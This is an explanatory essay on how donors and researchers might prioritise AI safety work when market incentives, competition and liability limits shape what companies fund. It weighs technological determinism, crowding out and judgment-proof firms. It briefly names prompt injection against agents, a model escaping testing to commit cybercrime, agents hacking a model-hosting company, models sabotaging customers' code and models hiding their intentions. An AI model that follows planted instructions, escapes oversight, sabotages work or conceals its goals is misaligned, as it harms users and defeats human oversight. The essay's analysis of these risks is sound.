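# How to prioritise AI safety work when market forces are strong but do not settle the outcome

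## The choice that funders and researchers face

AI safety work is research, policy or advocacy that aims to reduce severe harm from AI systems. Foundations, governments, universities and AI companies all fund some of it, but none can fund everything. Prioritising it means that funders decide which project gets the next grant, and researchers decide which project to spend the next few years on.

Suppose a donor has $10 million and four proposals to consider. One team wants to make today's AI agents more reliable. Agents are systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending emails or editing files, and the team would harden them against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. A small group of mathematicians wants to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. They hope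 for a theory that would still hold for systems far more capable than today's, and they admit that they will probably fail. Another team would study verification, which is how governments that agreed to limit the training of AI models could check that the others were complying. They might inspect data centres or count specialised chips. The last proposal is for policy advocacy, and would pay people to draft safety rules and argue for them with legislators.

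The donor can split the money among all four projects, but a researcher with five working years who gives each one fifteen months may finish none of them. Skill also matters more for the researcher. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

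### Why markets build AI and misprice some of its harms

Companies build AI because customers and investors pay them to. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that revenues from the most capable models had grown by more than 400% in a year by July 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It also reports that AI investment for 2026 was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. "Market forces" are the pressures that profit, investment and competition put on what companies build and when. They are strongest for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The second *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers who hold a model back for further testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

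The same pressure gives companies too little reason to prevent some harms. These harms are negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction that causes them. When somebody uses an image generator to make a fake intimate picture of a stranger, the stranger bears the harm, and the product's price is lower than its full cost to society. Bengio and colleagues use this example in the safety report, and add that the incentive to invest in safety weakens further when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Catastrophes are the extreme case because a company can lose at most everything it owns, and an engineered pandemic would cost the world far more.

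Competition may also override a firm's concern for its own interests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but slows arrival. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The model is stylised and cannot show whether the real market is above that size, but it does show that we cannot safely assume companies would never build something that is bad for them.

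Markets do give developers good reason to prevent some harms, though. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains or leaves. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) calls reliability and security concerns leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, so a developer that fixes them can expect to sell more. The donor therefore has to ask whether a company would do the proposed prompt-injection work anyway.

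### Measuring what a project adds

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. If a grant produces a defence against prompt injection in March, and a frontier developer would have released an equivalent one in September, the grant's counterfactual impact is six extra months of protection.

Displacement is the share of a funded project's results that someone else would have produced anyway. If a grant pays for five tests of whether a model can help with bioweapons, and developers' own staff would have written four of them, displacement is 80%. If the tests are equally valuable, $10 million then buys only what $2 million would buy in a field where nobody else was going to act. But low displacement doesn't prove that a project is valuable. A project on alignment theory, for example, may have no other funder because experts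 think it is hopeless.

Marginal value is the good that the next dollar or year of work does, rather than the average good done by all the work so far. The first team to study how inspectors might count AI chips may settle the basic design, leaving later teams only details to refine. The marginal value of another team can then be small even if the field has been very successful.

Estimating marginal value directly is hard. Many funders therefore start from a framework that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, created and 80,000 Hours developed further. It breaks the estimate into three factors:

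- Importance (which 80,000 Hours calls scale) is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Keeping AI systems under human control matters to everyone alive, whereas stopping chatbots from inventing legal citations matters mostly to courts and their users.
- Tractability (80,000 Hours' "solvability") is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. More research on keeping child abuse images out of training data might solve little, because the science is fairly mature and the bottleneck is getting developers to adopt it, so a doubling of work on adoption would probably solve more.
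- Neglectedness is how few resources, in money or people, already go to a problem. The problem's size does not enter here, because importance already counts it. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded seed grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems from AI risks, against $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024.

The precise version fits together as a product:

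> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The definitions have to be exact because the middle terms cancel. Somebody who uses "tractable" to mean "an extra dollar achieves a lot here" has already counted neglectedness, and will count it again in the last factor. Because the factors multiply, a problem that is a tenth the size of another but ten times as neglected gets the same score, other things equal.

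Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as a field grows. 80,000 Hours think that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the one before. Suppose one field spends $10 million a year, another spends $100 million, and doubling either would do equal good. A $10 million grant would double the small field's spending. It would raise the large field's spending by a tenth, which on a logarithmic curve is worth about 14% of a doubling. The grant would therefore do roughly seven times as much good in the small field. For a grant too small to change either field noticeably, the ratio would be ten.

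These scores can mislead when applied to AI safety. Neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for staying away. The usual count of resources also covers only direct effort, the work of people who set out to solve the problem. It leaves out company engineers who make agents dependable in order to sell them, so the problem looks more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours corrects for this in its tractability score, because doubling the direct effort will solve less of a problem if others are already making most of the progress indirectly. A donor who forgets this correction will overrate the projects that companies are most likely to duplicate.

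The framework also suits problems better than projects, although 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* says it can be used to compare projects within an area too. Two teams working on the same problem share its importance and neglectedness but might use the money very differently. Once a donor knows enough about a proposal to estimate its marginal value directly, that estimate should replace the three scores.

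Uncertainty does not by itself count against the alignment theory. The framework uses expected value, the size of each outcome weighted by its probability, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts as much as certainly solving a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours compare this to venture capital, where one large success can pay for nine failures, and point out that requiring rigorous evidence in advance would rule out all research and advocacy. This is difficult for donors to apply because nobody can observe the probability. If it is 0.1% rather than 10%, the theory is worth a hundredth as much, but the proposal might read much the same.

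### Whether, when and with what safeguards

Arguments about market forces often fail to separate three questions: whether advanced AI (systems that could do most of the work people now do) will arrive, when it will arrive, and with what safeguards. Someone convinced that companies will build such systems can conclude that safety work is pointless only if the fact that they will arrive also determines when they arrive and with what safeguards.

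On whether, the firmest answer comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. The three write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they hold that AI systems able to replace human workers will inevitably come, because the economic advantage is too large for any country to forgo. Yet even they allow that delaying a technology of this kind, or regulating its use, may be possible. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, rejects total determinism and argues that differential development is achievable. That term means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and it concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so a person could accept that all of them will arrive eventually and still pursue it. There is a technical side to the question as well. Market forces can ensure that companies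 try, but they cannot ensure success, and Bengio and colleagues count a plateau near early-2026 capabilities among the plausible scenarios for 2030. ("Capabilities" means what an AI system can do, whether or not it does it safely.)

Someone can conclude that a technology will be developed and still leave open when. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, wrote that the technology's progress was inexorable, but that people could change the order of development, the applications and the details of the rollout. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling on developers to slow how fast they improve capabilities, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. His change of emphasis is not evidence that a slowdown is achievable, and his company profits from the race he describes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should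 Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

The value of the four proposals depends heavily on timing. If the alignment theory needs eight years and the systems it is for arrive in six, the theory will be worth very little, however good the mathematics, unless someone secures a delay of at least two years. A delay does the most good if researchers have useful work to do in that time. The theory and the advocacy campaign can therefore make each other more valuable, and a donor who scores them separately will miss this effect.

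Two companies could release equally capable models in the same month with different safeguards, one with outside testing before release and monitoring for misuse, the other with neither. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The prompt-injection project mainly affects safeguards, although it might also affect timing through capability spillover, in which safety work unintentionally speeds up AI capabilities. Verification research and advocacy can affect both timing and safeguards, and either can be worth funding even if it does not prevent advanced AI forever.

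### Four families of view

People who have considered this choice fall roughly into four groups. Some believe that competition between companies and countries fixes the course of AI, and that safety work can change little of importance. Others accept that markets are powerful and conclude that donors should fund the safety work that companies have no commercial reason to do. A third group judges projects largely by how much they also make AI more capable, and its members disagree about whether safety research that does so causes more good than harm. The fourth group puts rules and public pressure first, because these can change what is profitable for companies.

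## The view that competition fixes the course of AI

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that people can do little to change. Barnett and colleagues hold a strong version of it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can obstruct but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now, because physics limits what works and economic incentives push everyone towards it. If they are right, the donor with $10 million will waste most of it whichever of the four proposals the money funds.

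### Inventions that two people made at once

Barnett and colleagues conclude from cases of near-simultaneous invention that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also cite the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Kelly (2010) had earlier reasoned from the same pattern that if we could replay history,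 very similar inventions should appear in a very similar sequence.

These cases are good evidence about individual inventors. If Whittle had never worked on jet engines, the world would still have had one in 1937. In the previous section's terms, displacement was close to 100%, and a grant to Hall would have had almost no effect on whether the world got cheap aluminium. A researcher who joins several well-funded teams already pursuing the same discovery should expect to have similarly little effect.

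The cases are much weaker evidence about what a whole society can decide. Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial economies with electric generators and demand for cheap metal. Neither man was indispensable, but we can't infer from this what would have happened if their governments had opposed the process. Dates of invention also aren't evidence about safeguards. Two engineers ran jet engines within weeks of each other, but that doesn't help us predict how often airliners will crash.

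For AI, the argument from simultaneous invention is mostly about computing power. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenues of the chip designer Nvidia that the hardware to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism before he joined Google DeepMind, gave a more general reason in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that the main ideas behind neural networks came long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once any doctoral student can afford to experiment, somebody will soon find out what works. A breakthrough can therefore come only within a certain window of time.

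Drago thinks particular decisions mattered much more. Google chose to publish the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Donors paid to start OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. He has no good evidence for "decades", because cheap hardware might have led some other company to make similar choices a few years later. But even a few years can be important. By Barnett and colleagues' own dates, GPT-4 came two years after the hardware for it, which is the same delay that the alignment theory in the earlier example needed.

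### What isolated societies had in common

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 and found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Both societies nevertheless had irrigated farms, street grids around central plazas, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved independently and ended up with the same arrangement of lens, iris and retina.

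The wheel is a bad example for them, although they include it among the inventions on which separate civilisations converged. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but, as Drago points out, did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows. He may underestimate how little a handcart helps on steep ground, but whichever explanation is right, these societies had the wheel and made very little use of it.

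Maas, in *No True Scotland*, identifies a deeper problem with the comparison. If we count a society as a civilisation only when it has stone monuments, roads and a standing army, we will find that all civilisations converged on these features. Cahokia, in the Mississippi valley, was a complex, hierarchical society without writing. Subsistence farmers in Neolithic Britain built Silbury Hill, which is comparable in age and volume to the pyramids at Giza. Maas concludes only that historians should count cases of divergence as well as convergence, not that societies can develop in any way they like.

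How much convergence we find also depends on how closely we look. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had armies, but only the Spanish could take theirs across an ocean, and this difference mattered more to the Aztecs than the similarities did. Dafoe says that scholars who study long stretches of history tend to become determinists, while those who study particular decisions tend to find choice everywhere. He thinks the patterns at both scales are real. For example, nearly every possible future could contain very capable AI, even if people keep control of it in only half of those futures.

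### Why a society might have to adopt a technology

Convergence alone doesn't explain why a society could not refuse a technology it disliked. Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition pressures societies to adopt it. Any group can ignore a new technology at first, but if a rival gains an advantage by adopting it, the group must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to the rival.

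Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms, until Japan had lost the technology. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. A revolution followed within about 15 years, and Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

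Japan could refuse firearms for so long partly because the sea made it hard to invade. An AI company has no such protection, since its customers can switch to a competitor within days. Still, Japan's case is less discouraging for AI safety than Dafoe's mechanism might suggest, because competition took two centuries to end the refusal, and two years would be enough for the alignment theory.

### Controls on technologies that have no substitute

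Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments have sometimes restricted valuable technologies, but argue that this is easy when a substitute works about as well and costs about as much. When a technology gives its adopters quick and overwhelming advantages, they expect every attempt to prevent it to fail. They give two historical examples. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press without stopping the growth of Protestantism, and smugglers took designs for industrial machinery abroad despite Britain's ban on exporting the machines. Four more recent cases allow a closer test.

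Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), a summary of historical case studies. Countries have sometimes lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year through restrictions of this kind. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries could burn coal or gas instead. But the restrictions helped to keep coal and gas competitive. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, companies built fewer plants because of regulation and public opposition, so engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply. Governments can also create a substitute on purpose. As Drago notes, they subsidised renewable energy well before it could compete with fossil fuels. Whether a technology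 has a good substitute therefore depends partly on policy, which weakens the argument that policy can work only where a good substitute already exists.

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because no conventional weapon can match them. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Yet most countries have never had any, the number of warheads has fallen far below its Cold War peak, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments failed to prevent the technology but partly succeeded in limiting its spread and use. Similar success with AI might not be enough, however. AI Impacts warn that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world, whereas the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of copies.

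**Encryption.** According to Barnett and colleagues, in the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a back door. They say the policy collapsed within five years because encryption software spread around the world over the internet. This history is a good guide to what would happen if a government tried to recall an AI model that anyone could already download, but a worse guide to controlling the training of a new frontier model, which takes large data centres full of specialised chips. AI Impacts expect the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. But they add that while inspectors can see that somebody is building a reactor, they may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. The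 verification team in the donor's pile is trying to solve this problem.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only one human generation has passed since it became feasible. This is reasonable, and it makes a ban on cloning poor evidence that countries could forgo AI, which pays its developers within months. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to develop but did not. It includes human genetic engineering, but only among the cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

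Two cases that AI Impacts did investigate are harder for a determinist to explain. Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. But climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented most research on it. Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

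So people do sometimes forgo technologies worth trillions of dollars. But the gains from these two would have gone to society at large, and it isn't clear that Pfizer, for example, would have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts says this uncertainty about who would have gained is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects AI developers to capture more of the value than the builders of nuclear plants could. None of these cases therefore refutes Barnett and colleagues' claim about technologies that quickly enrich whoever adopts them, and general-purpose AI seems to be such a technology.

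Drago objects that the claim is unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology, the determinist says that its advantage was decisive, and if they don't, that it wasn't. This would be a fair objection to anyone who judged the advantage only afterwards. But we can usually estimate beforehand how soon a technology will be profitable and for whom, and a country that gave up a fast and private gain of this size for several decades would prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. Drago's stronger objection is that they have narrowed their claim. They began with the whole course of technology, including the order in which technologies arrive, but the evidence supports at most the eventual arrival of a few especially profitable kinds.

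### Decisive people, better coordination and different paths

Some individual decisions have mattered a great deal. On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. We can't know whether his superiors would have launched a nuclear attack if he had reported the alarm as real, but he certainly made one less likely. His decision is evidence that large forces don't settle everything. However, it concerned the use of weapons that already existed, so it does not count against the claim that such weapons were bound to exist. It also gives little help to donors, because a donor in 1982 would have needed to know which officer would be on duty.

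Examples of people influencing a technology may be easier to find in its early years. Scientists avoided research on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within about two years. This shows how much influence one respected scientist can have while a field is small. AI is now a large field in which many people have staked their careers, and AI Impacts doubts that a similar taboo would still work.

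Social conditions can also change what an invention does. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, and it took off in Europe, where a few dozen letters were enough. Movable type did eventually spread, as a determinist can point out, but it reached some places centuries later than others, and the delay would have mattered to the people who lived through it.

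Another reply is that humanity might become better at acting together. Barnett and colleagues draw their evidence from centuries in which states mostly competed, so we can't infer from it what states would do if they could reliably check each other's promises. This is a sound objection to the word "inevitable", but it works as a plan only if cooperation improves quickly enough. If international institutions need a century to improve that much and AI needs ten years to develop, the improvement will come too late. The reply is most useful when it identifies something that could be ready in time, such as a working method for counting AI chips.

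Drago argues that top researchers can influence the course of AI because few people can advance the most capable models. He cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to a single researcher. If such people are that scarce, what they agree to work on affects how quickly AI develops and which kinds come first. But one researcher who leaves may slow only one company, since rivals can hire from the same pool, and researchers' influence will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research. Drago also suggests that Barnett and colleagues refute themselves by recruiting, because nobody needs to work for something inevitable. Recruiting is consistent with their view, though, since one can try to speed up what would have happened anyway, and they say openly that people can choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. Still, anyone who thinks a start-up can hasten AI accepts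 that its timing is not fixed.

Keller's reply in *Water Above the Ocean* concedes the most to this view and may also be the most persuasive. Keller agrees that the way a society produces things largely determines what the society is like, but argues that how a change happens still matters. Britain was going to lose its empire whatever anyone did, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller thinks that a faster transition to AI similarly leaves less time to prepare and so increases every risk. India and Canada differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the manner of the change mattered, but it does show that someone can be certain of an outcome and still have good reason to influence how it comes about.

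Keller also counts the harm done by delay, such as deaths in road accidents before self-driving cars arrive. Barnett and colleagues give such harm more weight, and want to speed up automation because they expect it to bring new medicines and great wealth. These are reasons to think faster automation would be better, but they don't support the claim that its speed is beyond our control, so a donor should judge the two claims separately.

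### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes a form of determinism that avoids most of these objections. His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. "Possible" means consistent with the laws of physics and the materials available.

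The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular inventions. Fast travel between continents is a capability, and jet engines are one way to obtain it. Bostrom expects completion because neglected research gets easier. A society may spend nothing on a capability for a century, but its instruments and general knowledge improve in the meantime, until a tiny effort is enough to obtain it.

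Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued, for example because of a permanent worldwide ban on one kind of AI. The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it would still be true if a catastrophe ended research for good and humanity never obtained the remaining capabilities.

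The conjecture also leaves open most of the questions that matter to a funder. Bostrom says the way we direct research money might bring some capabilities sooner. He adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and institutions, and on people's choices, and that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Barnett and colleagues directly disagree, because they think the order is roughly fixed as well. The conjecture sets no deadline, so someone who accepts it can consistently expect human-level AI in three years or in three hundred.

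The conjecture applies to protective technologies as much as to dangerous ones. If a sound theory of alignment is possible, humanity will eventually find it, provided that research continues. If the conjecture is right, then, a successful safety project makes a difference by producing a result earlier than it would otherwise have come. A delay could have lasting effects. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes ways advanced AI might make early choices permanent. For example, if people could live indefinitely and fix their own beliefs, those in power at the start might control society's values from then on. A protective technology that arrived a decade later might then come too late to help.

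### What a donor should do about determinism

Full determinism is the view that the arrival of advanced AI, its timing and its safeguards are all fixed. If it is true, all four proposals are worthless, and the donor should spend the $10 million outside AI safety, perhaps on people who will lose their jobs. If she thinks it is only 70% likely to be true, each proposal has 30% of the expected value it would have if determinism were false. All four shrink by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, but AI safety becomes less valuable relative to other causes, such as malaria prevention.

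Determinism about existence alone is the view that advanced AI will arrive, but that people can still influence when it does and with what safeguards. On this view, the donor should not fund a campaign whose only benefit would come from banning advanced AI forever. She can still fund all four proposals, but competition should influence how she does it. Dafoe warns against efforts that the system will fully offset, and a campaign that persuades one company to slow down may only send its customers to a less careful rival. Verification research is more valuable on this view because it might let several competitors slow down together.

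Weak determinism holds that competition makes some outcomes more likely but doesn't settle even which kinds of AI people will build. A donor who believes this can also consider trying to stop one kind of system or promote an alternative. Drago, for instance, wants investors to back AI that helps workers do their jobs instead of replacing them, and superhuman tools for narrow scientific problems. The historical cases suggest that such efforts are most likely to succeed when a substitute exists or money could create one, when the gains from the unwanted technology are slow or hard for one company to capture, and when outsiders can see who is building it. AI-designed human embryos might meet these conditions. A general-purpose AI that can do most office work probably doesn't, so the donor should assume it will arrive and spend her money on influencing when and how.

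## The view that donors should pay for what companies will not

Donors who want to pay only for safety work that companies have no commercial reason to do can draw on an economic argument from *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a September 2026 post on the EA Forum. (The forum is a website for effective altruists, who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good.)

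### How a gift can replace a company's own spending

AI companies spend money on safety partly because it improves their brand and prevents harm that would bring lawsuits or regulation. Because returns diminish, a profit-maximising company will spend more on safety only until another dollar there would earn no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. The post calls this an equilibrium because the company then has no reason to move money in either direction.

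Suppose a company reaches this point when it spends $100 million protecting its agents from prompt injection. A donor then pays an outside team to do $10 million of the same work and publish it. If the company still spent $100 million, its last $10 million would earn less than it could elsewhere, so it cuts its spending to $90 million. The total is still $100 million, and the donor has in effect given the company $10 million to spend on something else.

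Economists call this crowding out. In general, if a company wants W dollars of some kind of work and a donor supplies G dollars of it, the company will pay for the remaining W − G, or for nothing if G is larger than W. The total is the larger of W and G.

A donor can easily miss this effect if she checks only whether anyone else would fund the outside team. She also needs to ask what work the company will stop doing once it has the team's results, because output that merely replaces that work is not extra.

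We can derive the same result from a more detailed model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes a developer that sells access to its language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers, and an accident might be bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency's cost per sale is:

> cost = a + b ÷ N^β

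Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much imperfect training can add to it, and β is how easily the model learns from safety training data. N is the effective amount of that data, made up of the agency's own data plus a contribution from the developer's. Each extra example costs the agency the same amount but saves less than the one before, so the agency stops collecting at some value of N. If a donor gives every agency 1,000 equally useful examples, each will collect 1,000 fewer and N will not change, provided that each had planned to collect at least that many and that the developer's safety work and fees stay the same. Tsoy writes about companies and regulation rather than donors, but the result follows from his equations.

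The money that a gift frees might even do harm, as the post's author expects companies to use most of it to race faster. An employee who does commercially useful safety work at least costs the company a salary, whereas published outside work is free and saves money for every company that uses it. But the harm is probably small. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 at an estimated $5 billion or more, and $10 million is at most 0.2% of that. The post's author also thinks the effect is minor, and adds that a donor who trusts a particular company could count its savings as a benefit.

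### When a gift adds something

A company won't cut its own spending if it can't use the donor's work as a substitute. No frontier developer has a large team working out how governments could count chips in each other's data centres, so a grant for verification has little company work to replace. Independence can also make donor-funded work and company work poor substitutes for each other. Trout points out that American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and that buyers have more reason to trust these ratings than a manufacturer's own. Similarly, an outside test of whether a model can help with bioweapons may convince a regulator when the developer's own test would not. Many projects are partial substitutes for company work. If $4 million of the donor's $10 million replaces company work, the company cuts its spending from $100 million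 to $96 million, and total spending rises to $106 million.

A gift also increases total spending if it is larger than what the company would have spent. If the donor gave $130 million for prompt injection, the company would spend nothing and the total would rise by $30 million. Few donors can outspend a frontier developer on work it badly wants, but donors can easily outspend it on work it hardly wants. If the company would have spent only $2 million on research into whether its models hide their intentions, a $10 million gift adds at least $8 million.

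This means a donor shouldn't infer from underinvestment alone that her gift will help. Suppose $500 million of prompt-injection work would be best for society, but the company wants only $100 million. The company is spending far too little, yet the donor's first $10 million adds nothing, because the company will cut its own budget by the same amount. She needs to know how much of this kind of work the company would pay for without her.

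Lastly, a gift can change how much the company wants. If outside researchers discover that a model sabotages its customers' code, the company may decide to spend $120 million instead of $100 million. A matching grant could have a similar effect. If the donor pays 20 cents of every additional dollar, more safety becomes cheaper for the company, whereas a fixed gift leaves the price of the next dollar unchanged. Events can move the equilibrium too. The post's author thinks that companies' commercial interest in safety rose sharply after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a company that hosts AI models. (In a separate argument, the author says that work which prevents such visible failures may also reduce the pressure for government action.)

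### Why companies want too little

Trout expects fierce competition to make companies invest considerably in preventing frequent accidents that cost customers money, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. He contrasts these with accidents that harm people who never bought the product, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. Suppose a $50 million precaution would lower the chance of a $20 billion loss to strangers by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $200 million to those strangers, but it may be worth nothing to the company unless the company expects courts to make it pay for the loss.

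Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI, because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. The previous edition of their report, the International AI Safety Report (2025), drew on economic theory and evidence from other fields because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

Tsoy's model suggests that a developer may underinvest even when its own customers suffer the harm. If safer training would save the travel agencies $100 million, the developer can charge them more for access, but it has to bargain over the price. If it could get only half of the savings, it would not spend $60 million on the training. The agencies, however, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each can take customers from its rivals by lowering its costs.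 Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, so it can't be used to predict how much companies will invest in preventing catastrophes.

Suppose a $30 million research project would save each of five companies $10 million. The project is worth $50 million to the industry, but no company will pay for it alone if the others can use the results for free. Trout expects this problem to be serious in AI safety, because ideas and algorithms spread more easily than machinery, and because someone has to pay for exploratory research before anyone knows whether it will work. He excludes much routine work. For example, companies have extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He is concerned with less mature research, such as new designs that engineers could mathematically prove safe. He calls public grants "essential"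 for exploratory work.

Trout infers this shortage from the features of the research and does not measure it. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, as we would expect if competition discourages such spending, but later work contradicted it. Companies can have a reason to overinvest in research that rivals can't copy, because it lets them take market share. So the case for donor funding is strongest when the results will be public and no company can use them to gain an advantage over its rivals.

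**A company can't lose more than it is worth.** Economists and lawyers call somebody judgment-proof if they don't have enough assets to compensate the people they might harm. If a company worth $50 billion could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, a precaution that lowers the probability by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion to society. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by at most $50 million. Limited assets can also encourage precautions, because a company that is likely to go bankrupt may as well spend money on them that it would otherwise have to pay to victims. Trout notes that this matters less for rare disasters.

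Liability has limits besides bankruptcy. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in a commentary that a large enough disaster might leave no working courts to award damages. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil considers a developer who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Such a developer has some reason to be careful, but Weil thinks people do not feel their own death as heavily as the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilisation.

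Experts disagree about how important this cap is. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists the judgment-proof problem as one of three main causes of underinvestment, along with the race between developers and slow regulation. Trout (2024) also wrote that existential risks create an "extreme judgment-proof problem". A year later he examined whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, most of which insurers could feasibly cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while many start-ups might go bankrupt. To his surprise, he concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

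His figures are from mid-2025, and AI revenues have grown several-fold since, so fewer frontier developers would now fail at $20 billion. But even the largest company could not pay for an engineered pandemic that cost tens of trillions of dollars. The 2025 conclusion is compatible with the earlier one because the cap matters a great deal for the catastrophes that many safety donors care about most, though little for accidents of the size that insurers cover.

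Trout now puts more weight on the race for market share, in which research on rare catastrophes gives a company no reliable advantage. As evidence of neglect, he cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Fewer chose the strongest answer, "much more", when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey is weak support for his view because it measured what researchers want, not what companies spend. Trout works for an AI insurer and proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, although he says his employer did not fund the research.

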